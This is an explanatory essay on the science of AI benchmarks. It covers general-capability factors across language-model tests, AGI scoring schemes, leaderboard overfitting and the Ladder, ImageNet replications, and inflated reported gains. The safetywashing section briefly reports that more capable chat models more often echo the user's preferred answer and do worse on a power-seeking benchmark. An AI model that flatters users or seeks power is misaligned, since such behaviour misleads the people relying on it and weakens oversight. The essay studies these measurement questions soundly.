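If one general ability lay behind the scores on most tasks, a company would need to do less of its own testing, because a model that did well on published tests would probably also do well on photographed invoices. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether people have such an ability. That year, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones.

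### From correlations to a general factor

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for the same pattern in 591 language models. The table shows the correlations between scores on four of their tests. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, and the other two are sets of MMLU questions.

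| | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Mathematics | European history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| European history | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Column sum | 2.98 | 3.06 | 3.21 | 3.27 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. To see how much of the variation a single dimension can account for, we can put the four tests on a common scale and add up each model's scores. A test's correlation with that total is its column sum in the correlation matrix divided by the square root of the sum of all sixteen entries (√12.52, or 3.54). The four correlations are 0.84, 0.86, 0.91 and 0.92. The square of each is the share of that test's variance that the total accounts for, and these shares average 78%. If the tests were unrelated, the average would be 25%.

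Principal component analysis finds the weighted total, called the first component, that makes this average as large as possible. In this example, equal weights are almost the best. Factor analysis is similar but describes only what the tests share, leaving out whatever is specific to each test, such as random error. If one dimension dominates, psychologists call it a general factor, or g.

A general factor can appear even if no general ability exists. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a cause, and lists several theories in which g is only a summary. One is Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated small skills and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. In a set of four such tests, the first component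 would account for about 70% of the variance, although the scores have 100 separate causes. Another theory, mutualism, holds that developing one ability makes it easier to develop others. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books.

### General factors in language models

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard in March 2024 and removed those that were too similar, leaving 591. Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40–50% of the variance.

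Part of the difference comes from random error, which weakens correlations and is greater on short tests. Tests for people are short because people get tired, while a model can answer thousands of questions. But even on the six shortest tests, the models' average correlation was 0.63. The narrow range of the tests probably matters more. Nine of the 12 are sets of MMLU questions, and none tests spatial ability or short-term memory. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same answer format tend to rank models similarly, so some of this factor may reflect skill at multiple-choice questions.

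The research group Epoch AI covers a wider range of tests with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 39 benchmarks in 2025 and has since added more. The ECI assumes a single dimension from the start, so that it can compare models that never took the same tests. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses the values that best fit the known scores:

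expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 50% and one with an ECI of 160, 73%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, notes that real scores may start above zero because models can guess, and may level off below 100% because of errors in the benchmark.

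Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The original GPT-4 scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. However, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. A rise from 126 to 138 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 162, so the steady 14 points a year partly results from the chosen curve.

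A single dimension of ability fits the scores fairly well. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so sharing a subject such as mathematics makes only a small difference. Epoch AI warns that including models released over a long period inflates these correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

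### What remains after the main dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the index leaves out. The first component accounted for about half of the variance in scores, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. This is less than Ilić and Gignac's 66%, as one would expect from a more varied set of tests. Many models had not taken all the tests, so Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may have made the common pattern look stronger.

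A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but comparatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest were all OpenAI models. The other components were no larger than random data would produce.

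In Krakauer's smaller but complete set of scores, from 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer also argues that models have been growing more specialised. On four of the benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish such a change.

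Krakauer's other evidence comes from removing the first component from the 19 models' scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average across all ten was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden, but the arithmetic would produce this result anyway. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero. A model with a positive remainder on one test must therefore have negative ones elsewhere, and for five tests that alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and primary-school word problems with short programming tasks (0.53).

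### Size, shared data and developers' attention

The scores rise together partly because newer models are better at most things. But when Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance.

Model size might also explain why scores on different tests rise together. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. This explanation could be compatible with general ability, since adding parameters might improve one underlying ability that raises every score. In that case, a researcher who removes the effect of size also removes part of the ability.

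Shared training data could also produce the pattern. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a model trained on a larger or cleaner collection may score higher in history, law and programming at once. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified or merged versions of the same few originals, so they inherit the same strengths and weaknesses.

Developers' attention is the explanation that matters most for prediction. Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of that work because customers want every ability. Suppose a rich company buys training data for law, programming and medicine, while a poor company buys none. The rich company's model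 will lead on all three tests even if nothing learned from one subject helps with another.

Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. An uncontaminated test of something unusual would be a better check, because the ECI should predict scores on it only in the deep world. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. A company with an ordinary task, such as reading invoices, can expect the index to be useful in either world, because developers have probably worked on that task. Relying on the index is riskier for a task that no developer had in mind.

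### Separating size from ability

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. The thesis uses 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Removing the effect of size from each task lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the average correlation between mental tests in people. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation between tasks, but much of it remains.

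Kearns then built a "structured capabilities" model, which combines an ordinary factor model with scaling laws. In a factor model, hidden abilities plus error produce the scores. Scaling laws predict performance from an AI model's size. In Kearns's model, size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores, with room for error at each stage. The relationship between ability and score is an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, because a score can't fall below the level of guessing or rise above 100%.

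The ordinary straight-line model found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. The structured model found three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single factor was illusory. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same result, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, rather than the separation of size from ability, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. All three new factors still rose with size.

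Kearns also tested how well the structured model predicts scores. For each of the 19 tasks, it estimated abilities from the other 18, learned from the lower-scoring 80% of AI models how those abilities related to the withheld task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. Its average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components and 3.561 for model size alone. It beat the principal components method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and a single task about sequences of events accounts for about 70% of the gain. There is stronger evidence that both methods predict scores on a withheld task far better than size does.

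### Scoring models on a human profile

A strong general factor does not mean that a model is capable. A group of models that were all poor at everything could produce one, as long as those that did better on one test also did better on the others. People who speak of artificial general intelligence usually mean a wide range of abilities at a human level, not a general factor.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human abilities that Freiesleben also uses, and give each a maximum of ten points. Their two scored models got these results:

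| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tasks describe what to test instead of giving a fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best questions available at the time. This makes it harder to train a model for the test, but two testers may give the same model different scores.

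In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website, so the table is out of date. The zero for memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, may have stayed accurate for longer than the others. The consultancy Forrester's September 2026 blog post *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can learn during a session but cannot keep what it learned afterwards. It also reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which improved its memory. A tester would therefore have to decide whether to score the model alone or together with the software around it.

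Because the ten abilities are weighted equally, a model with full marks for everything except memory storage would get 90%. Reynolds (2025, *From Checklists to Clusters*) objects that equal weights treat intelligence as a flat checklist, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, a zero on any ability would make the total zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, which would hide the progress between them. The ten separate scores are more informative than either total.

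### Do human categories fit machines?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that borrowing the list of abilities from psychology stops anyone from quietly dropping the areas where a system does badly, because the theory fixed all ten in advance. However, the weights and the adaptation of each test were new choices made for AI.

Ilić and Gignac sorted their 12 tests into four categories that psychologists had developed by studying which abilities go together in people. The categories fitted language models badly, and the resulting statistical model gave impossible values (negative variances). They had classed HellaSwag as a reasoning test, for example, but it correlated at 0.95 with Winogrande, which they had classed as a reading test, and at only 0.45 with another reasoning test, on elementary mathematics. The tests for reading and for specialised knowledge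 merged into one group.

This is not conclusive, because Ilić and Gignac considered their reasoning tests mediocre, and reading and knowledge are also hard to separate in people. A study of 6,701 schoolchildren found a correlation of 0.91 between the two. But Kearns argues more generally that researchers should derive categories for machines from machines' own scores, because people have no equivalent of training-data contamination or scaling laws.

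The human categories are useful as a checklist for finding out which human abilities a machine has, but they are much less reliable for predicting abilities that nobody has tested. An employer can assume that a person who is excellent at mathematics and writing will remember today's instructions tomorrow. GPT-5, however, got full marks for mathematics and writing and zero for storing new memories.

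### Safety benchmarks that tracked capability

If general capability raises most scores, it may also raise scores that developers present as evidence of safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the first component, which accounted for 71% of the variance, of the models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

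Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.79 for MT-Bench, which measures how well answers match human preferences. The general capability component accounts for 71% of the variance in the capability benchmarks, so its typical correlation with them is about √0.71, or 0.84. ETHICS scores therefore tracked general capability about as closely as scores on an ordinary capability test did. A company could train a larger model, get a better score on ETHICS and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

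The choice of formula can have the same effect. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while model B is right 90% of the time and always states 100%. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident. The Brier score, often used to compare calibration, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. A gets 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 and B gets 0.1 × 1² = 0.10, so B scores better because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, good Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated with it at only 0.20.

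Some safety scores got worse as capability rose. More capable chat models were more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer (a correlation of −0.67 between capability and safety), and they did worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventures (−0.50). On BBQ, the correlation was −0.37 for questions that don't give enough information to determine the answer, but 0.77 for questions that do. This may partly explain why Desai and colleagues and Ai2 later found that overall BBQ accuracy behaves like a reasoning score.

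When scores on a safety benchmark correlate closely with capability, a higher score is poor evidence that safety research produced the improvement. The improvement can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer for someone asking about medicines. Researchers can look for the effect of safety research by comparing a model with others of similar capability. If those models usually score 70% on a truthfulness test and the new one scores 78%, something other than capability must explain the extra eight points, possibly safety training. Ren and colleagues recommend that makers of safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability.

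A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good either, because random scores would also produce one. With only 26 models, moderate correlations are imprecise. Discrim-Eval, which tests for discrimination in decisions such as approving loans, has a correlation of 0.33, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.64.

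## Has the field overfitted the tests it shares?

Statisticians recommend locking a test set away until a project is finished, so that the test data stay independent of the model. Machine learning researchers publish theirs online and reuse them for years. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to textbook statistics, benchmarks reused this way should have stopped working long ago.

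### How a leaderboard gives away its answers

Scoring many models on one test set is fairly safe if nobody adjusts a model after seeing the results. Suppose a test has n = 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and researchers fix k models in advance. The probability that at least one score misses the model's true accuracy by more than ε is at most

2k e^(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 models, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 3.6 percentage points of its true value. With a million models, that margin grows only to 4.7 points.

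The formula no longer applies once people use one score to choose their next submission. Someone who answers "yes" to everything and then changes the first answer to "no" will see the score rise by 0.025 points if the change was right and fall by the same amount if it was wrong. Repeating this for every question reveals the whole answer key, without any model.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that resembles ordinary research. A participant submits 1,000 random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then answers each question by a majority vote among the kept lists. These lists are right on about 50.6% of the questions on average, and the vote combines their small advantages. By a rough calculation, the final list would score 61% after 1,000 submissions and 81% after 10,000. On new questions it would score 50%, because every list was random.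 A researcher who tries many settings and combines the ones that did slightly better on the test set is doing much the same thing, usually without meaning to cheat.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise shows the previous best again. With a margin of one percentage point, changing a single answer out of 4,000 has almost no chance of changing the displayed score, so the participant learns next to nothing about that question. A lucky batch of changes can still raise the displayed score, but it can rise by a full point at most 100 times, which limits what anybody can learn however often they submit. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error an attacker can create grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is now the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error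 grows no faster than (log(k)/n)^(1/3). Going from 1,000 submissions to a million multiplies √(k/n) by about 32 and the Ladder's bound by 1.26. Hardt later improved the guarantee by adding randomness (*Climbing a shaky ladder*, 2017).

Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. The Ladder therefore does little harm to honest competitors, though this contest hardly needed it because the participants had barely overfitted. It is weaker against someone with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also cannot protect a test whose answers anyone can download.

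### New test sets for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether years of reusing the same test sets had caused the overfitting that theory allows. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid crowd workers to check them. The new test sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and nobody had tuned a model on any of them.

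Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, yet the models stayed in nearly the same order. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
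| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

If the drop came from overfitting, later models should suffer most, because they follow more rounds of tuning on the same images. A gain on the old test would then shrink on the new one. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The ImageNet results lie close to the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so a model that was 10 points better on the old images was about 11 points better on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, even though researchers had probably tuned more heavily on that smaller, cheaper dataset.

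Recht and colleagues suspect that the new pictures were slightly harder. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about a point. For ImageNet, crowd workers selected, from a grid, the pictures that showed, for example, a particular breed of dog. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled, that differed in how often workers had selected the pictures. Where the average selection rate was 73%, models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. They scored 3.2 points lower at 85% and 2.1 points higher at 93%. This detail of the procedure can move accuracy by about 14 points, so a claim that a model has passed "human-level accuracy" on ImageNet means rather little.

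This experiment cannot rule out overfitting that changed every model's score by the same number of points. Kaggle contests are better suited to finding it, because the site splits each test set, usually at random, into a public part for the leaderboard and a private part that decides the winner. The two parts should be equally hard, so overfitting would make public scores better than private ones. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two parts in 120 contests and found little sign of overfitting. Public and private scores matched closely even in a contest with 35,247 submissions. Where the best entries did seem overfitted, the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had larger gaps, but these had other faults, such as a public test set of 90 examples or data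 from only seven people. The paper suggests 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

Kaggle contestants know that hidden data will decide the prize, so they have reason to distrust a lucky public score. But researchers who publish results on a public benchmark usually face no second test.

A new test set made in the old way would probably miss another kind of overfitting, in which models learn the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' accuracy on the original ImageNet labels with their accuracy on corrected ones. The two rose together among earlier models, but the connection weakened among later ones. Some models matched the corrected labels more often than the original labels did. Further gains on the original score may therefore come partly from learning the labellers' habits. Recht and colleagues copied the original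 labelling procedure, so a model that had learned those habits would have kept its advantage on their new images.

### Rankings survive where accuracies do not

In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes from such results that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, because rankings carry over to new data and accuracies do not. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) put this to a severe test in *ImageNot* by building a dataset similar in size to ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it.

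Both datasets have 1,000 classes with about 1,000 pictures each. ImageNet includes 147 categories of dog, while ImageNot's classes are unrelated nouns such as "cleats" and "batter". Software chose ImageNot's pictures from the web by their captions, and nobody checked them, so many of the labels are wrong. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network designs, ranging from AlexNet to recent ones, from scratch on ImageNot. They gave every design the same tuning budget, fixed beforehand, so that they could not keep adjusting until the designs ranked in the expected order.

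The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy was lower on ImageNot (about 40% to 60%) than on ImageNet (57% to 85%), but on both the best design scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet. This is good evidence that researchers competing on ImageNet found better ways to classify pictures in general. It is weaker evidence about the order of designs with close scores, since some of the nine were nearly tied. Salaudeen and Hardt also chose designs that had become popular, and a design that worked only on ImageNet would have been less likely to become popular.

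Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how classifiers can keep their ranking when their accuracy falls. Each classifier has a skill s, each picture has a difficulty τ, and the probability of a correct label is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all pictures are equally difficult, two classifiers with skills of 1.0 and 1.5 score 84% and 93% at a difficulty of 0, and 69% and 84% at a difficulty of 0.5. The ranking stays the same and the gap widens from 9 points to 15, much as happened on the new test sets. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

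Wrong labels can be similarly harmless. If someone flips 20% of the labels in a yes-or-no test at random, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74% and one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%, so the better model still ranks first. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group has proved that when annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect just one label per item. This assumes that the mistakes don't favour one model over another, as they do when one model has memorised the answer key.

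None of this explains why reuse did so little harm, when the random-list attack shows that it could have done a lot. One possible explanation is that researchers, rather like the Ladder, respond when a method clearly beats the previous best and ignore small fluctuations, so little information about the test set gets into their designs. Another is that the models they try are too alike for reuse to do much harm. These models are trained by similar methods on the same data and make many of the same mistakes, whereas the attack depends on freedom to submit any list of answers. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour one explanation over the other.

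### Unequal practice among language models

Researchers who competed on ImageNet generally trained their models on the same pictures, but developers of language models choose their own training data and often keep it secret. That data may include the test questions, as with SWE-bench Verified.

Fresh questions help with that problem. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) ranked a set of open models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and on GSM-plus-mini, a set of altered GSM8K problems. The two rankings were already consistent, which suggests that memorised answers did not determine the order. But the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, a less similar mathematics test, differed greatly.

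Researchers cannot tell how much a model has practised a kind of question by testing it on new questions of that kind. A model trained on thousands of primary-school word problems will do well on new ones, but may be no better at other mathematics. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such practice "training on the test task" and distinguish it from training on the test itself, which is cheating or an accident. Practising the task is legitimate, and developers can do it systematically. For example, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the text for training.

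Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems corrected for unequal practice by fine-tuning every model on the same task data (giving it a short round of extra training) before testing it. On MMLU, newer models had seemed better than older ones of comparable scale. The researchers report that after the correction, old and new models followed the same scaling law. "Emergence", the apparently sudden arrival of abilities once models reach a certain size, also largely disappeared, because accuracy began to rise at much smaller sizes. Hardt's conclusion about ImageNet therefore doesn't automatically apply to language models, because unequal practice can change how they rank.

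### A weak entry that changes the winner

Language models can attempt almost any task, so leaderboards often combine many benchmarks into one ranking, and this creates a difficulty familiar from the theory of voting. In this invented example, a leaderboard ranks models by their average position across five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 90 | 85 | 40 |
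| Law | 88 | 84 | 35 |
| Science | 86 | 80 | 45 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 66 | 63 |
| Programming | 55 | 62 | 58 |

Before C enters, A is first on three benchmarks and second on two, so it leads with an average position of 1.4 to B's 1.6. C is much weaker overall, but it comes between B and A in mathematics and programming. A therefore drops to third on both, and its average becomes 1.8. B stays at 1.6 and now leads, although neither model has improved or got worse.

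Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular combined benchmarks can reorder the leaders, and that more varied tasks make a combined ranking more sensitive to such irrelevant changes. The example shows why, since no third model could have put B ahead if A had beaten B on all five benchmarks.

A leaderboard can avoid this reversal by averaging the scores themselves. A then averages 75.8 and B 75.4, whether or not C takes part. But raw averages give more influence to benchmarks with widely spread scores, which the person who picks the benchmarks may not have intended.

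### Giving every model the same preparation

If benchmarks disagree mainly because models have practised different tasks, giving the models the same practice should make the rankings more similar. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this idea in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, which produced 1,464 models, and then tested each on questions held back from its training.

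They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs without fine-tuning and 88% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest changes came in tests that had looked like outliers. For example, the average τ between NQ-Open, a question-answering test, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

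After fine-tuning, a single component also accounted for 86% of the variance in scores. Some of the variation that earlier studies found beyond the general factor may therefore have come from uneven practice rather than distinct abilities. Fine-tuning does not seem to have created the models' common ranking, because how well the base models predicted text before fine-tuning was a good guide to how well they did afterwards.

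The agreement may still be somewhat overstated, because the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and larger ones do better on most tests. This range cannot explain the improvement, since the same models were used both times, but agreement may be weaker among models of similar size. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to help more than a fifth of the models. The method requires access to a model's weights or a fine-tuning service, so outsiders cannot apply it to every commercial model.

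Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a ranking of potential, which is what a company needs if it plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents. A company that will use the model without fine-tuning should care more about the ordinary score, even though the models have had unequal practice.

Choosing practice material is also difficult because many tests have no training set. Wang and Heckel found that one small model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on which of several reasoning datasets they used to fine-tune it. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer, which the model trains on first to learn the format. The model then answers each test question repeatedly and trains on the test questions, treating its most common answer to each as correct. Changing the first question changed the results by less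 than a point. To check that models were not just adapting to particular questions, they trained on half of the test and found that accuracy was nearly equal on both halves.

Wang and Heckel then applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions beat the original by 27 points on average. When all the models had the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept its lead. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning were gains in familiarity with the task.

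That conclusion depends on what the models learn from their preparation, which is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Researchers made several of the fine-tuned versions the same way. If such training improves reasoning, the original model gained the same improvement during preparation, which would explain why the gap closed. The experiment shows that the original model could reach similar scores without being given more than one answer, so whatever the fine-tuned versions had gained was easy to acquire. Testing the prepared models on a quite different kind of reasoning problem would help to distinguish better reasoning from familiarity with mathematics tests, which should be of little use there.

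## How do researchers' own choices raise the results they report?

Several of the gains in mathematical reasoning that researchers announced in early 2025 disappeared when Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-ran a set of open models under a standard set-up in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Those gains reflected neither better reasoning nor familiarity with the test. Such inflated results need not involve fraud. Every experiment requires choices about data, settings, comparisons and reporting, and researchers who make or change them after seeing results tend to pick whatever makes their method look better. Methodologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom.

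### Lucky runs

A language model picks its words partly at random, and a number called the random seed determines which words it picks. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each on the 2024 AIME exam, which has only 30 questions, and accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points between seeds. One small model, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7% over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If its scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten runs would average about 36%. A researcher who published only that run would report a gain of about seven points without having changed the model.

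Several teams had trained this model further and reported improvements. The Open-RS team reported gains of 10–15%, but the audit found no statistically significant gain. DeepScaleR, which was also trained from this model, did keep its gains in the audit. It averaged 37.0% on the 2024 exam. On the 2025 exam it averaged 30.3%, compared with 22.3% for the original model. Models trained on the worked solutions of stronger models also kept their gains.

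The problem is older than language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) studied reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. They trained one algorithm ten times to control a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. There are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, so one split shows that such a difference can occur but not how often. Still, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the papers Henderson's team reviewed, and the team's own paper, used five seeds or fewer.

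In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured how much such choices raise results on 2,047 tabular datasets. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Picking the best of ten random seeds raised AUC by 0.045 on average, and picking model settings by their test results raised it by 0.040. Each choice raised the result on 92% of the datasets. The gain from picking seeds disappeared at about 5,000 rows, but half of the datasets had fewer than 2,000.

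Roth also found that changing the metric changed the models' ranking on 31% of the datasets. A researcher who chooses a metric after seeing the results therefore has a fair chance of finding one that favours the new method.

### Weak baselines

A new method can also look good because the baseline did badly. Researchers may spend months adjusting their own method and then run the baseline with its default settings. Henderson and colleagues found that switching between two common network sizes changed the score of PPO, a standard algorithm, from about 2,790 to 61 on a simulated hopping robot. Almost any new method would beat the version that scored 61.

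Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, tested this in recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or films. They found 18 conference papers from 2015 to 2018 that proposed neural networks for the task, but could reproduce the results of only seven. They kept the settings originally reported for the neural networks and tried 35 settings for each simple method that had any to adjust, such as one that suggests items similar to those a user already likes. Simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

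One of the six was the Collaborative Memory Network. Its inventors compared it with a similar-items method but did not report how they tuned the baselines. On data from the review site Epinions, the network put the right item among its top five suggestions 42% of the time, while suggesting the site's most popular items to everybody succeeded 54% of the time. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), concluded that conceptually simple methods can outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks. Weak baselines also persist when researchers compare a new network only with earlier networks, because it can beat those without beating the simple methods.

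In physics, the baseline is often a conventional program that solves the equations for how fluids move. Such a program can trade accuracy for speed. Suppose it takes 100 seconds to get within 0.01% of the right answer and one second to get within 1%, while a neural network takes two seconds to get within 1%. A researcher who compares the network with the slow, accurate run will report that the network is 50 times faster, even though it takes twice as long as the conventional program at equal accuracy.

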